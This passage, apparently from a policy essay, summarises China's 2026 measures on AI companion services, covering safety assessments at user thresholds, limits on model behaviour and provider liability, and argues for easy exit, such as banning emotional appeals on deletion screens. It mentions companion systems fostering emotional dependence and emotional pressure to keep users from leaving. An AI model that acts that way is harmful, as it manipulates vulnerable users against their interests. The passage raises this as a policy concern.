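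Five government bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* notes that Article 10 contains a design requirement. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that the measures also limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the rules took effect.

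Requiring companies to measure dependence would make them monitor users' emotions closely, and a company could use the same information to find the people least able to leave. Making it easier to leave carries less risk. Chen and Hiniker describe an American order that required Match Group, a dating company, to simplify cancellation after it had used misleading messages about admirers to sell subscriptions. A similar rule for companion apps could ban emotional appeals on the deletion screen and let users take their chat history elsewhere. Users might still miss a companion they left, but the approval of those who stayed would be slightly better evidence of alignment.
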